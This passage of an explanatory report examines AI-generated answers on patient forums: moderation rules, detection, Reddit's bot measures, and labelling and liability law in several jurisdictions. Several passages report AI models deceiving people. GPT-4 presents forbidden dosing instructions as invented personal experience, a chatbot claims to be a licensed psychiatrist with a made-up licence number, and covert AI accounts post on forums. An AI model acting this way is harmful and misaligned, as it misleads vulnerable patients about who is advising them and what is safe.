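It also matters who leaves. *Engagement or entanglement* reports that on another large question-and-answer site, the fall was greatest in technology, and less expert users contributed fewer questions and answers. If patient forums lost people in the same way, they would keep most of their experts at first. But many experts on patient forums first came as frightened newcomers. One House086 member urged others to use AI for test results so that they "would not have to ask around". Newcomers who do this may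 not stay long enough to help others.

So far, there is no sign that people have stopped asking for advice in online communities. Ibrahim and Zaki compared monthly posts in 26 Reddit advice communities, including r/AskDocs, with posts in 90 hobby communities. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities between the winter and spring before ChatGPT's release and the same months a year later. The margin of error rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. By 2024–25 the relative increase was 24%, but the cause is uncertain because Google had by then signed its deal with Reddit and introduced AI search summaries.

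This conflicts with *The Impact of ChatGPT on People’s Engagement with Online Advice Communities*, which compared 17 Reddit communities with themselves a year earlier and estimated a fall of 8.3%. Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found that different types of community were already diverging by similar amounts, so a fall of 8.3% may have nothing to do with AI. Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison with hobby communities is more convincing.

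The result is less clear for 29 support communities, including r/depression and r/stopdrinking. Their posts fell by about 2% relative to the hobby communities, with a margin from −8% to +5%. Before ChatGPT, they had been gaining on the hobby communities by an average of about 11% a year, so a flat result could be a slowdown. But the earlier estimates varied so widely that a 2% fall is well within the normal range.

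The number of people starting threads on House086 returned to its peak level in 2022 and 2023, according to *Online Health-Seeking Behaviors and Information Needs Among Patients With Lymphoma in China*. Those figures end before DeepSeek made AI a common subject on the forum. House086's growth had already slowed after 2020, as patients moved to groups on the messaging app WeChat and to commercial health sites, so the forum can lose experienced members for reasons unrelated to AI.

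Correction depends on the members who answer questions, but all these health figures count only the people who ask them. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to collect individual posting histories, because following people through grief and crisis communities could reveal who they are. A forum could therefore gradually lose the members best able to spot a mistake while receiving as many questions as ever, and these figures would not show the loss. By 2026, some senior members of House086 were again sending newly diagnosed people to AI when the forum gave them few replies.

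## What rules have moderators and platforms set, and can they enforce them?

Some health communities ban AI answers, some ask members to disclose them, and others have no rule about AI. Moderators can't reliably enforce a rule that depends on knowing whether AI wrote a reply, though honest members may follow it anyway. Reddit's March 2026 measures target automated accounts, so they don't catch people who paste in a chatbot's answers. Moderators can more easily enforce rules about what a reply contains, such as a ban on recommending doses, but judging medical content takes knowledge that many volunteers lack.

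### From a ban to no rule

TheMednet, a site where physicians answer medical questions, has one of the strictest rules. Its *AI Guidelines for Physicians* prohibit members from posting AI-generated answers. Members may use AI only as they might use a scribe, to organise and express their own ideas, which would presumably include translating their own answer with a chatbot. The site removes posts that break the rule and may restrict repeat offenders. Other readers may be unable to tell whether AI generated an answer or only helped a physician express it.

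In May, Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *How to use the HIFA forums*, announced a provisional rule for Healthcare Information For All (HIFA), a global health forum with 20,000 members. It asks members who use AI for any message to "please indicate this", which covers correcting spelling as well as pasting in a whole answer. The rule on r/suboxone encourages disclosure but doesn't require it.

Mayo Clinic Connect, a patient forum run by an American hospital group, accepts AI text only as a supplement to a member's own account. In *What is Generative AI?*, Young (2025), the forum's director, asks members to start with their own story and add short AI quotations if they wish. Members should not post "long AI essays" or AI answers alone. They should also include the prompt they used, and they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they post. Young disclosed in a footnote that Microsoft's Copilot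 chatbot had helped review and edit the guidance.

Asking for the prompt is a good idea because it gives readers information that an "AI-generated" label leaves out. For example, readers who see that a member asked a chatbot why a medicine is dangerous can understand why the answer dwells on the dangers. One member who commented on Young's guidance had just heard an AI summary about mycobacterial infections, a subject the member knew well after seven years on the forum. The summary's information was at least ten years out of date and had no link to its sources.

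Health communities that allow AI answers only in marked threads are hard to find. Mittal and colleagues propose the reverse, a tag that discourages AI replies to a particular post. They suggest it for posts that ask for lived experience or medical expertise, or that involve high risk. The tag would let people who want a human reply say so in advance, while others could still accept an AI answer. It would depend on members' honesty as much as a ban does.

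The cancer charity Macmillan appears to have no rule about AI posts on its forum. Macmillan's *AI is a really useful tool if used correctly* presents members' accounts of using AI and directs people who want trusted information to the charity's nurses and advisers. It is unclear whether r/AskDocs has a rule about AI answers.

General rules can cover AI answers without mentioning them. HealthUnlocked hosts patient communities, most of them run by charities and patient organisations. Under its *Community Guidelines*, members agree to post information drawn primarily from their expert knowledge or personal experience, and to give references for third-party information where possible. Versus Arthritis' *Community Guidelines* require members of the charity's forum to credit any content that isn't their own. A pasted chatbot reply would break either rule if the member presented it as their own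 knowledge.

### Written rules are rare in support communities

The largest count of AI rules, *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024), covers Reddit as a whole, using the published rules of English-language subreddits from July 2023 and November 2024. Of the 227,737 subreddits present both times, 1,348 (0.6%) had a rule about AI in 2023 and 2,808 (1.2%) had one in 2024. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

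The researchers give no figure for health communities. For social support, their closest category, their percentages imply that about 1.9% of subreddits with published rules had a rule about AI in 2024. The figure for all subreddits with published rules was 4.3%.

Lloyd and colleagues suggest that members of support communities may already agree about AI, since communities tend to write rules after something has gone wrong. One of their examples, r/introverts, had no AI rule but emphasised "authentic connections". Many support subreddits may also be too small to have had a problem. The count could also have missed policies in subreddits' wikis or announcements, because it covered only their official lists of rules.

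Most AI rules were a poor model for a health forum. About 31% concerned images and 7% text, and many came from subreddits about art or celebrities. A flat ban, the most common approach, appeared in 55% of the rules, and 18% dealt with disclosure. Inaccuracy would probably be a health forum's main concern, but fewer than 1% of the rules gave it as a reason. The figures are also two years old, and AI did not become a common subject on House086 until January 2025, after the second count.

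### What enforcement cost moderators in 2023

Lloyd and colleagues interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023, all of whom had already begun enforcing such rules. None of the moderators' largest communities was a health subreddit, but several of their worries apply to health subreddits too. Seven moderated communities meant for authentic human interaction and thought AI text defeated that purpose. Four were worried about accuracy. One of these four, a moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, said that the moderators were "not going to be the arbiter of correctness".

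Eight moderators feared that AI would spread distrust, partly because members would accuse each other of using it. A moderator of a political subreddit treated such accusations as incivility. An accusation could be more hurtful on a patient forum because it may imply that the person invented their illness.

Twelve of the moderators looked for telltale phrases or formatting to spot AI text. Six looked at the poster's account for signs such as a sudden change in writing style. Four noticed when a post didn't fit the community's usual way of writing, and four relied on their knowledge of the subject. The researchers withheld the exact clues so that posters couldn't learn to avoid them. Nobody tested how often the moderators were right.

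Six moderators also pasted suspicious posts into detectors, though most of those who used technical tools knew the tools were unreliable. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, a fiction subreddit, found that the detector flagged every poem as AI-written and attributed this to the poems' length ("It's just short"). A moderator of r/changemyview still found detectors useful as one check among several, and always tried to talk to the poster as well.

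When a network of automated accounts posted AI text on r/AskHistorians, the moderators struggled to remove it quickly enough. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive said AI was far from the most common reason for removing a post but considered it the most threatening problem. The interviews include no figures for the hours moderators spent on this work. Some moderators believed AI posts had become less common after a ban, but the remaining posters may have become harder to catch.

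Reddit has since let people hide their posting history, one of the clues moderators use, so ordinary members can't always check it. Moderators complained that operators of automated accounts were exploiting this, according to PPC Land (2026). Patients also have good reasons to hide their history, so a hidden profile is weak evidence against anyone.

### Judging a dangerous reply

Moderators who stop trying to identify a reply's author still have to judge its advice. Wang, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Challenges in Content Moderation for People Who Use Drugs (PWUD)*, interviewed seven moderators of r/Drugs, r/researchchemicals and r/MDMA, communities that try to reduce the harm drugs do to people who take them. The interviews were mostly about replies written by people, but a moderator would need the same knowledge to judge a dangerous AI answer.

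In one moderator's example, someone who has never taken opioids asks how much of a particular opioid to take, and a commenter cheerfully recommends an amount. The moderator recognised the amount as far too much for a beginner and potentially lethal, but someone without that knowledge would see only a friendly answer. Another moderator said members' replies need checking because people can give dangerous advice while trying to help. New moderators are expected to know something about drugs and to be active at least four days a week, which makes recruitment difficult.

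Removing dangerous content isn't always the safest choice. One moderator used to delete any post that mentioned the poster taking opioids with benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or alcohol. The moderator later came to think that several members explaining the danger might persuade the poster more than one removal notice would. This works only if members object, and they often didn't on House086 and in the Facebook groups described earlier.

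Automated filters save work but handle context badly. Reddit's AutoModerator can remove or flag posts that match patterns chosen by moderators. Moderators need to block requests for drug dealers because Reddit has closed subreddits that allowed them. But the filter can also catch someone describing a past experience, and it removed a question about how long a drug stays in the blood because the question resembled a forbidden one about drug tests. One rule still checked for the misspelling "stuffs" after the scammers who used it had gone. A filter for phrases typical of chatbots could likewise become outdated as models change, and it could also catch people who write that way.

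The moderators were open to using language models themselves. One wanted a tool that would put obvious spam at the top of the queue and flag posts about drug interactions for a person to review. It could help moderators find dangerous advice sooner, whoever wrote it, but someone would still have to check for mistakes.

### Reddit's labels and human checks

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new measures against automated accounts on 25 March 2026. Accounts that use automation in permitted ways now carry an [App] label. The label has one version for apps built on Reddit's developer platform and another for other automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit labels accounts that developers register and others that it identifies itself, but a seller whose account poses as a patient has no reason to register it.

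If an account shows signs of automation, such as posting unusually fast, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is behind it. Accounts that fail may face restrictions. Reddit expects these checks to be rare and is considering several methods. The simplest is a passkey, a way of signing in that requires someone to do something on a device. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Reddit as saying that this shows only that "a human probably did something". One person could use passkeys to confirm several accounts.

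Biometric services such as World ID can confirm that an account belongs to a unique person without giving Reddit a name. Reddit would use government ID only where the law requires it, and says it would never receive users' real identities. That promise matters on health forums, where many people want to keep their illness private. Several Reddit users said they would leave if identity checks became compulsory.

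Reddit also said it removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees their posts. These removals were a long-standing operation and not part of the new measures, according to a correction PPC Land made to its article. The figure doesn't show how many of the accounts used a language model or posted about health, so it can't be used to estimate how many AI answers Reddit keeps out of patient forums.

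None of these measures would stop a real person from pasting in an AI answer, since they can pass any check that they are human and may post only twice a week. Huffman chose not to act site-wide against AI-written text, calling it "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)", but each community can still set its own standards. Account labels also miss members who include chatbot output in their own posts, as Feng He observed on House086.

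The label can also mislead readers into thinking a person's comments are automated. A moderator who runs a small program for routine tasks might receive an [App] label despite typing every comment by hand. Huffman acknowledged this grey area, and Reddit encourages people to use separate accounts for automation.

False suspicions could also lead to more than an unpleasant exchange. Reddit plans to treat members' reports, including comments that call someone a bot, as evidence when it looks for automated accounts. Some users feared that people would exploit this to silence others, and Huffman's announcement included no specific safeguards against it. On a patient forum, someone with an unpopular view about a treatment could have to show that they are human.

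### One suspected reply and four choices

Suppose someone on an arthritis forum takes methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, and has just been prescribed an antibiotic. They ask whether anyone has taken both. A member who usually writes a line or two replies with five tidy paragraphs. The member begins, "I've been on methotrexate for six years," and says that most antibiotics are fine, so there is no need to change anything. The reply doesn't mention trimethoprim, a common antibiotic that can cause a life-threatening fall in blood cells when taken with methotrexate.

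When a moderator suspects that a chatbot wrote a reply, the chatbot may only have translated it. For example, the member may really have taken methotrexate for six years and written the answer in Polish. The moderator can ask the member how they wrote the reply, add a note to it, correct its medical content or remove it.

Asking the member privately does the least damage to their reputation. It would help to ask how they wrote the reply and whether they have taken an antibiotic with methotrexate themselves. But if the suspicion is wrong, an ill person still has to defend their writing and may feel unwelcome. The answer may also take days, and a dishonest poster can lie. Some charities' existing rules fit this approach. Versus Arthritis contacts members about its concerns and treats warnings and bans as a last resort. Macmillan has asked members to report suspected violations rather than confront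 people publicly, and Marie Curie, an end-of-life charity, asks members to assume good intentions.

A public note such as "this may be AI-generated" warns readers immediately. But if the moderator is wrong, the note makes readers doubt a true account of, say, six years of treatment, and the member has no good way to prove it is true. People whose writing already attracts suspicion would be wrongly flagged more often. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Schools differ from patient forums, but moderators' guesses could be biased in similar ways.

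Correcting the content does almost no harm if the suspicion is wrong, because the omission is dangerous whoever wrote the reply. The moderator could write that trimethoprim and methotrexate can be a dangerous combination, and that the person should check with a pharmacist or doctor before taking the antibiotic. But the moderator has to know this or find someone who does. A mistaken correction can also do harm, as the false reassurance about a laboratory result on House086 showed. Correcting the advice also does not show whether the six years of treatment are real.

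Removing the reply protects people who haven't read it yet. But if the suspicion is wrong, the forum loses a real patient's experience and perhaps the patient, and the seeker may lose the only reply they received. Even if the suspicion is right, removal alone can leave the seeker in danger, because they may already have read that there is no need to change anything and won't learn about trimethoprim from the removal. The drug forums' moderators reduce this problem by explaining the removal to the person who posted, but the seeker needs an explanation too.

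The moderator should therefore correct the advice first, then ask the member about it privately. Some forums give moderators other options. In 2024, HealthUnlocked's *How communities are safeguarded?* listed editing a post and closing it to replies, as well as deleting it and contacting the author. Editing could remove the false reassurance while keeping the member's own story, provided the moderator makes the change visible.

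### Rules about authorship and rules about conduct

Rules about conduct have a practical advantage, because the moderator in the example could act on the missing warning at once but might never establish who wrote the reply. Some conduct rules still require a moderator to find out more than others do.

| Rule | What the moderator has to establish | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | Whether a model wrote the reply | Careful posters escape and some honest writers are accused |
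| Disclose AI use | Whether a model wrote a reply that has no disclosure | Honest members attract distrust and dishonest ones don't |
| No doses or treatment instructions | Whether the reply contains any | It can also remove useful accounts of members' own treatment |
| Cite sources for medical facts | Whether the source exists and supports the claim | Checking takes time and sometimes expertise |
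| No invented experience | Whether the poster really had the experience | The text alone can't show this |

Health communities had conduct rules long before chatbots. Mayo Clinic Connect asks members to share their own experiences but not tell others what to do. The opioid-recovery subreddits had rules against prescriptive guidance, and GPT-4's replies often broke these rules in Mittal and colleagues' test. Moderators could have acted on many of those replies without an AI detector, but they might also have had to remove many members' replies under the same rules.

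Models don't always follow a forum's written rules. Mittal and colleagues note that GPT-4 did best on some of the subreddits' written rules, perhaps because it had encountered them in training. It avoided promoting a clinic or product in 98.8% of replies and encouraging sales or exchanges of drugs in 96.2%. But it did much worse on the written rules against prescriptive guidance and stigmatising language. A member could paste the forum's rules into a chatbot along with the question, which would probably help a current model more than relying on it to have learned them.

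A strict ban on mentioning doses would also stop patients from sharing experiences such as "I felt ill when my dose went from 10 mg to 5 mg." Forums could allow these reports and still forbid instructions such as "cut your dose to 5 mg", as long as readers can trust that the reports are true. AI makes them harder to trust because a model can present a forbidden instruction as an invented personal experience, as GPT-4 did in the opioid study.

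Moderators therefore can't enforce the rule against invented experience from the text alone, although it concerns conduct. They can look for contradictions in the poster's history, and members with the same illness can ask follow-up questions, but the poster can use a chatbot to help answer those too. The rule has one advantage over a ban on AI, which is that it allows a patient to translate a true story with a chatbot but prohibits a seller from typing a false one by hand. Marie Curie's rule against deceiving or misleading others already covers the seller.

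Conduct rules would allow some AI answers. A reply could cite a sound guideline, avoid doses and claim no experience, yet disappoint someone who came to hear from another patient. Bereaved people, for example, may object to an AI reply with no medical errors. Only a rule about authorship addresses that objection. Such a rule may influence members who paste in AI text because they want to help and don't realise that others mind.

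A disclosure rule is probably more useful than a ban for this purpose, provided that moderators don't remove posts because members disclosed using AI. Otherwise, members would quickly learn to stop disclosing. Mayo Clinic Connect's approach is a reasonable compromise because it lets members include AI text openly and makes them responsible for it. No one has published a measurement of how many members comply.

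Forums also need to check whether their other rules encourage people to use AI. r/changemyview requires posts to be at least 500 characters long so that people put some thought into them. When one poster was accused of using AI, they readily admitted it and blamed the minimum length, saying "I just asked ChatGPT to do it." A health forum that wants short, truthful accounts from patients should avoid rewarding length.

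## Must AI answers be labelled by law, and who is liable for a harmful one?

A member who pastes a chatbot's reply into a patient forum usually has no legal duty to label it in the European Union or the United States, but does in China. EU law puts its duties on companies that build AI systems and people who use them professionally, so it covers automated accounts and answers that platforms generate much better than pasted replies. Liability for harm is less settled. US law strongly protects sites from claims over what members post, but lawyers disagree about whether that protection covers text written by a site's own AI.

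### What Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out labelling rules that distinguish the provider of an AI system, which develops it and offers it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses it professionally. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current wording. Three of the duties can affect text on a forum.

| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions | Applies from |
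|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Provider | This is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated | Provider | The AI only does standard editing or barely changes the user's text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose that AI wrote or altered text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Deployer | A person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

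The December date comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026. It gave providers of existing systems four more months to start marking their output but did not delay the duties to notify people or disclose published text.

Readers can't see a machine-readable mark. In text, it might be a statistical pattern in word choice that software can look for. The pattern can survive copying and pasting, but rewriting weakens it, and a short reply contains little of it.

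Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities. The guidelines are the most detailed reading of Article 50 so far, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, and it has not yet ruled on any of the four cases below.

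### A member pastes a chatbot's reply

Suppose a member of a lymphoma forum answers another patient's question by pasting in a chatbot's reply. The chatbot's provider had to tell the member that they were dealing with an AI, but it does not have to tell the forum's readers, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude cases in which another person passes on the AI's output. The member does not have to disclose this either, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The forum is not a deployer because it only hosts the text. The guidelines encourage it, but do not require it, to preserve existing labels and help readers recognise AI content.

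The exemption does not cover people acting professionally. If a charity employs a nurse to answer questions on its forum, the charity is the deployer of any AI the nurse uses for that work. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a volunteer physician on r/AskDocs, who is unpaid but answers as a doctor. Even professionals must disclose AI use only in text meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Public health counts, and one of the guidelines' examples is an article about how diets affect a disease in middle-aged women. Advice about one patient's dose might not count, even on a public forum.

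China's rules do cover community members who post AI answers. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025. AI providers must add a visible label to chatbot text, or display one beside it, and put a hidden label in the metadata of any file. People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. Nobody may maliciously remove or hide a label.

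Platforms in China must provide that tool and check uploaded files for hidden labels. They then tell readers that content is AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, possibly AI-generated if only the poster has declared it, or suspected of being AI-generated if they find other traces. These rules presumably apply to House086. But pasted text has no file metadata, so a forum has to rely on the member's honesty or on detection, which is unreliable for short texts.

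The UK's Online Safety Act contains no general duty to label AI text. If a member posts a chatbot's reply, the Act treats it as user-generated content, just like a reply typed by hand, and an outside bot can count as a user. Sites must deal with illegal content and protect children from some kinds of harmful content, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Bad medical advice to adults is usually legal, so the Act seldom obliges a forum to remove it. Knowingly sending false information with the intention of causing non-trivial harm can be a crime, but a member who believes the chatbot does not commit it.

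If pasted AI advice injures someone in the United States, the forum has strong legal protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a site or its users as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Forums and their volunteer moderators can generally rely on this even if the forum received a complaint and left the reply up.

Section 230 may also give some protection to a member who posts a chatbot's answer. In Barrett v. Rosenthal (2006), the California Supreme Court ruled that it protected a woman who had reposted another person's article in online newsgroups. A member could argue that the chatbot's answer likewise came from someone else, the chatbot's company, but the member wrote the prompt and chose to post the result. No court appears to have decided this. The argument would not cover anything the member added, such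 as a false claim to have taken the medicine.

Even without Section 230, the injured patient would have to prove that the member owed them a duty of care and that the advice caused the injury. American courts have been reluctant to impose such a duty for published information. In Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a book about wild mushrooms liable to two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on it. A clinician who gives a patient individual advice runs a greater risk of liability than an ordinary member, because a court might find a doctor–patient relationship.

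In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content until the host knows about it, and then the host must act quickly. An inaccurate reply about a medicine is often not illegal, so a complaint about it may not trigger any duty.

### A company runs an automated account

An AI account that replies to patients by itself is the clearest case for a label under EU law. European Commission guidelines list AI bots on social media among the systems that must be disclosed as AI, even in a single exchange. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for someone, must also disclose whom it acts for, which would help a reader if the account belonged to a supplement company. A line in the terms of use isn't enough, and neither is a vague name such as "assistant". In some contexts, including health advice, the guidelines call for reminders as well as an initial notice.

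An operator could hardly argue that the account is obviously a machine. The guidelines rule out that exception where the general public, including children, elderly people or people with disabilities, may encounter the system and find it less obvious that it is a machine, as is the case on many patient forums.

Responsibility is less clear when a company rents someone else's bot. The bot's provider must build in the notice, while the company's duty as a deployer covers only published text on matters of public interest. A company that modifies the bot and runs it under its own name becomes a provider. Programs that post fixed phrases fall outside the definition of AI, so Article 50 might not cover the accounts that leave one-word answers on the dementia forum.

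Research may be another gap. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the guidelines apply this exemption to an experiment on whether people can recognise an AI. Researchers who ran secret AI accounts on a patient forum, like those the University of Zurich team ran on r/changemyview, might therefore escape Article 50 if they had developed the system solely for research. They would still have to follow data protection law and research ethics rules.

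In the United States, the duty to disclose AI use depends on the state. A California law in force since 2019 prohibits using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An account that only gives bad advice would not break it. In 2026, seven states had enacted eight chatbot laws by July, most of them requiring disclosure, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Several do not take effect until 2027. Legislators wrote these laws mainly for people who talk to a chatbot directly, so someone who reads a bot's comment in a thread may not count as a "user" under all of them.

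A company will struggle to escape liability by blaming its chatbot for a harmful answer. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a financial loss from a fare is much easier to prove than an injury from medical advice.

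### The platform displays its own AI answer

A platform that offers its own question-answering AI is usually the provider, so it must tell people in the EU that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission gives chatbots built into online platforms as an example of systems that are not obviously AI. A general statement that a website uses AI does not meet the requirement.

Under the guidelines, text is not "published" if only the person who asked a chatbot can see it. An answer that appears beside a thread without anyone asking for it, as Reddit's Related Answers did, is published if everyone can read the page, so the platform may have to disclose AI authorship as a deployer. The exception for human review would rarely apply, because it requires someone with relevant knowledge to check the facts, not just correct the spelling.

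The Digital Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for enforcing these rules on AI built into the largest platforms, which the EU designates under the Digital Services Act. A correctly labelled answer can still be dangerous, and Article 50 gives moderators no right to switch AI answers off.

Whether an American platform is liable for a harmful AI answer depends partly on how courts read Section 230. The law protects a site only from claims over information supplied by another "information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A platform that helps to create an answer can therefore lose its protection.

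Platforms can argue that an AI answer only reorganises what members wrote, much as a search engine does. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a Google search preview joined text from separate legal cases, making a man appear to be involved in a case of indecency with a child. A federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Google.

The argument against protection is that a language model composes new sentences. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), another federal appeals court held that a site loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the two legislators who wrote Section 230, have said that it should not cover generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230, but the Court decided the case without settling the question.

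A platform's liability may differ from one sentence of an AI answer to the next. The platform has a strong defence for quoting a member's post exactly, and probably for choosing that post over others. A faithful paraphrase is harder to classify. The defence is weakest for a claim that no member made, like the unsupported ones that Goyal and colleagues found in Reddit Answers. On this reasoning, Reddit would have a stronger defence for linking to a member's post praising heroin than for giving a dose its AI had invented.

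No US appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text written by a site's own language model. Two prominent rulings from May 2025 turned on other questions:

- In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the company behind the chatbots he had used. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, including product liability. The company had not relied on Section 230 in asking for dismissal, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.
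- In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors, and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

The Georgia ruling suggests that a prominent warning could help a platform in court, although a defamation claim differs from one for a physical injury. A New York bill, S7263, would limit that defence. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, people could sue a chatbot's owner or operator over advice that would count as unlicensed professional practice if a human gave it, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human would not prevent liability. The bill had not become law when it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

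Manatt Health counted about 20 state bills on AI liability in 2026, none of which had passed by July. In Congress, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would require AI developers to take reasonable care and would let injured people sue.

A revised EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets an injured person claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence. But it does not treat information itself as a product. The Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021, when it ruled that a newspaper from the Austrian publisher Krone was not a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. No court has yet decided whether to treat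 a wrong dose from a chatbot as a software defect or as incorrect information, like the newspaper's advice.

### A seller's AI text poses as a doctor

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits any term, letter or phrase in an AI system's advertising or functionality that implies its advice comes from a licensed human health professional. It applies to those who develop or deploy the system. Each use of a prohibited term, letter or phrase is a separate violation, and the licensing board for the profession can seek a court order to stop it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law*.

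The law clearly covers a seller who runs a chatbot called "Dr Lee, MD" on a forum. It is less clear whether it covers a seller who asks an ordinary chatbot for a reply written as if by a doctor and pastes it into the forum. The seller could argue that the false claim is in the post and not in the AI system's "functionality". That argument may make little difference, because older California laws already prohibit people without a licence from using titles that imply they have one. The chatbot's developer might also be responsible for producing the wording, but no court appears to have ruled on that.

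Similar state laws passed in 2026 are mostly narrower. Colorado, Georgia and Idaho prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health providers, Manatt Health reports. Tennessee has a similar law, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, and Hooper Lundy describes one in Nebraska. These laws would not cover a seller whose chatbot posed as a cardiologist. None of the bills covering health professions more generally had become law by July.

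Pennsylvania is trying to use an older law instead, the ban on practising medicine without a licence. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, alleging that one of its chatbots had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a made-up licence number. The state argues that the company itself broke the law. If that argument succeeds, a regulator could stop such a chatbot before anyone proves an injury. No court had ruled on the claim by July, according to Manatt Health.

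In the EU, a seller acts professionally and so cannot use the exemption for personal use. Advertisements generally do not have to disclose AI text, but the European Commission does not exempt those that make health claims. An anonymous seller would also have trouble relying on human review to avoid disclosure, because under the guidelines the person or company with editorial responsibility is expected to publish their identity and contact details.

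Many sellers pose as patients, which doesn't imply a licence and so doesn't break AB 489. Ordinary consumer law is more useful against them because it applies whether a person or an AI wrote the post. EU law bans traders from posing as consumers and from falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones attributed to people who do not exist. But the authorities first have to find the seller, which can be difficult when the account is anonymous, like the promotional one on House086.
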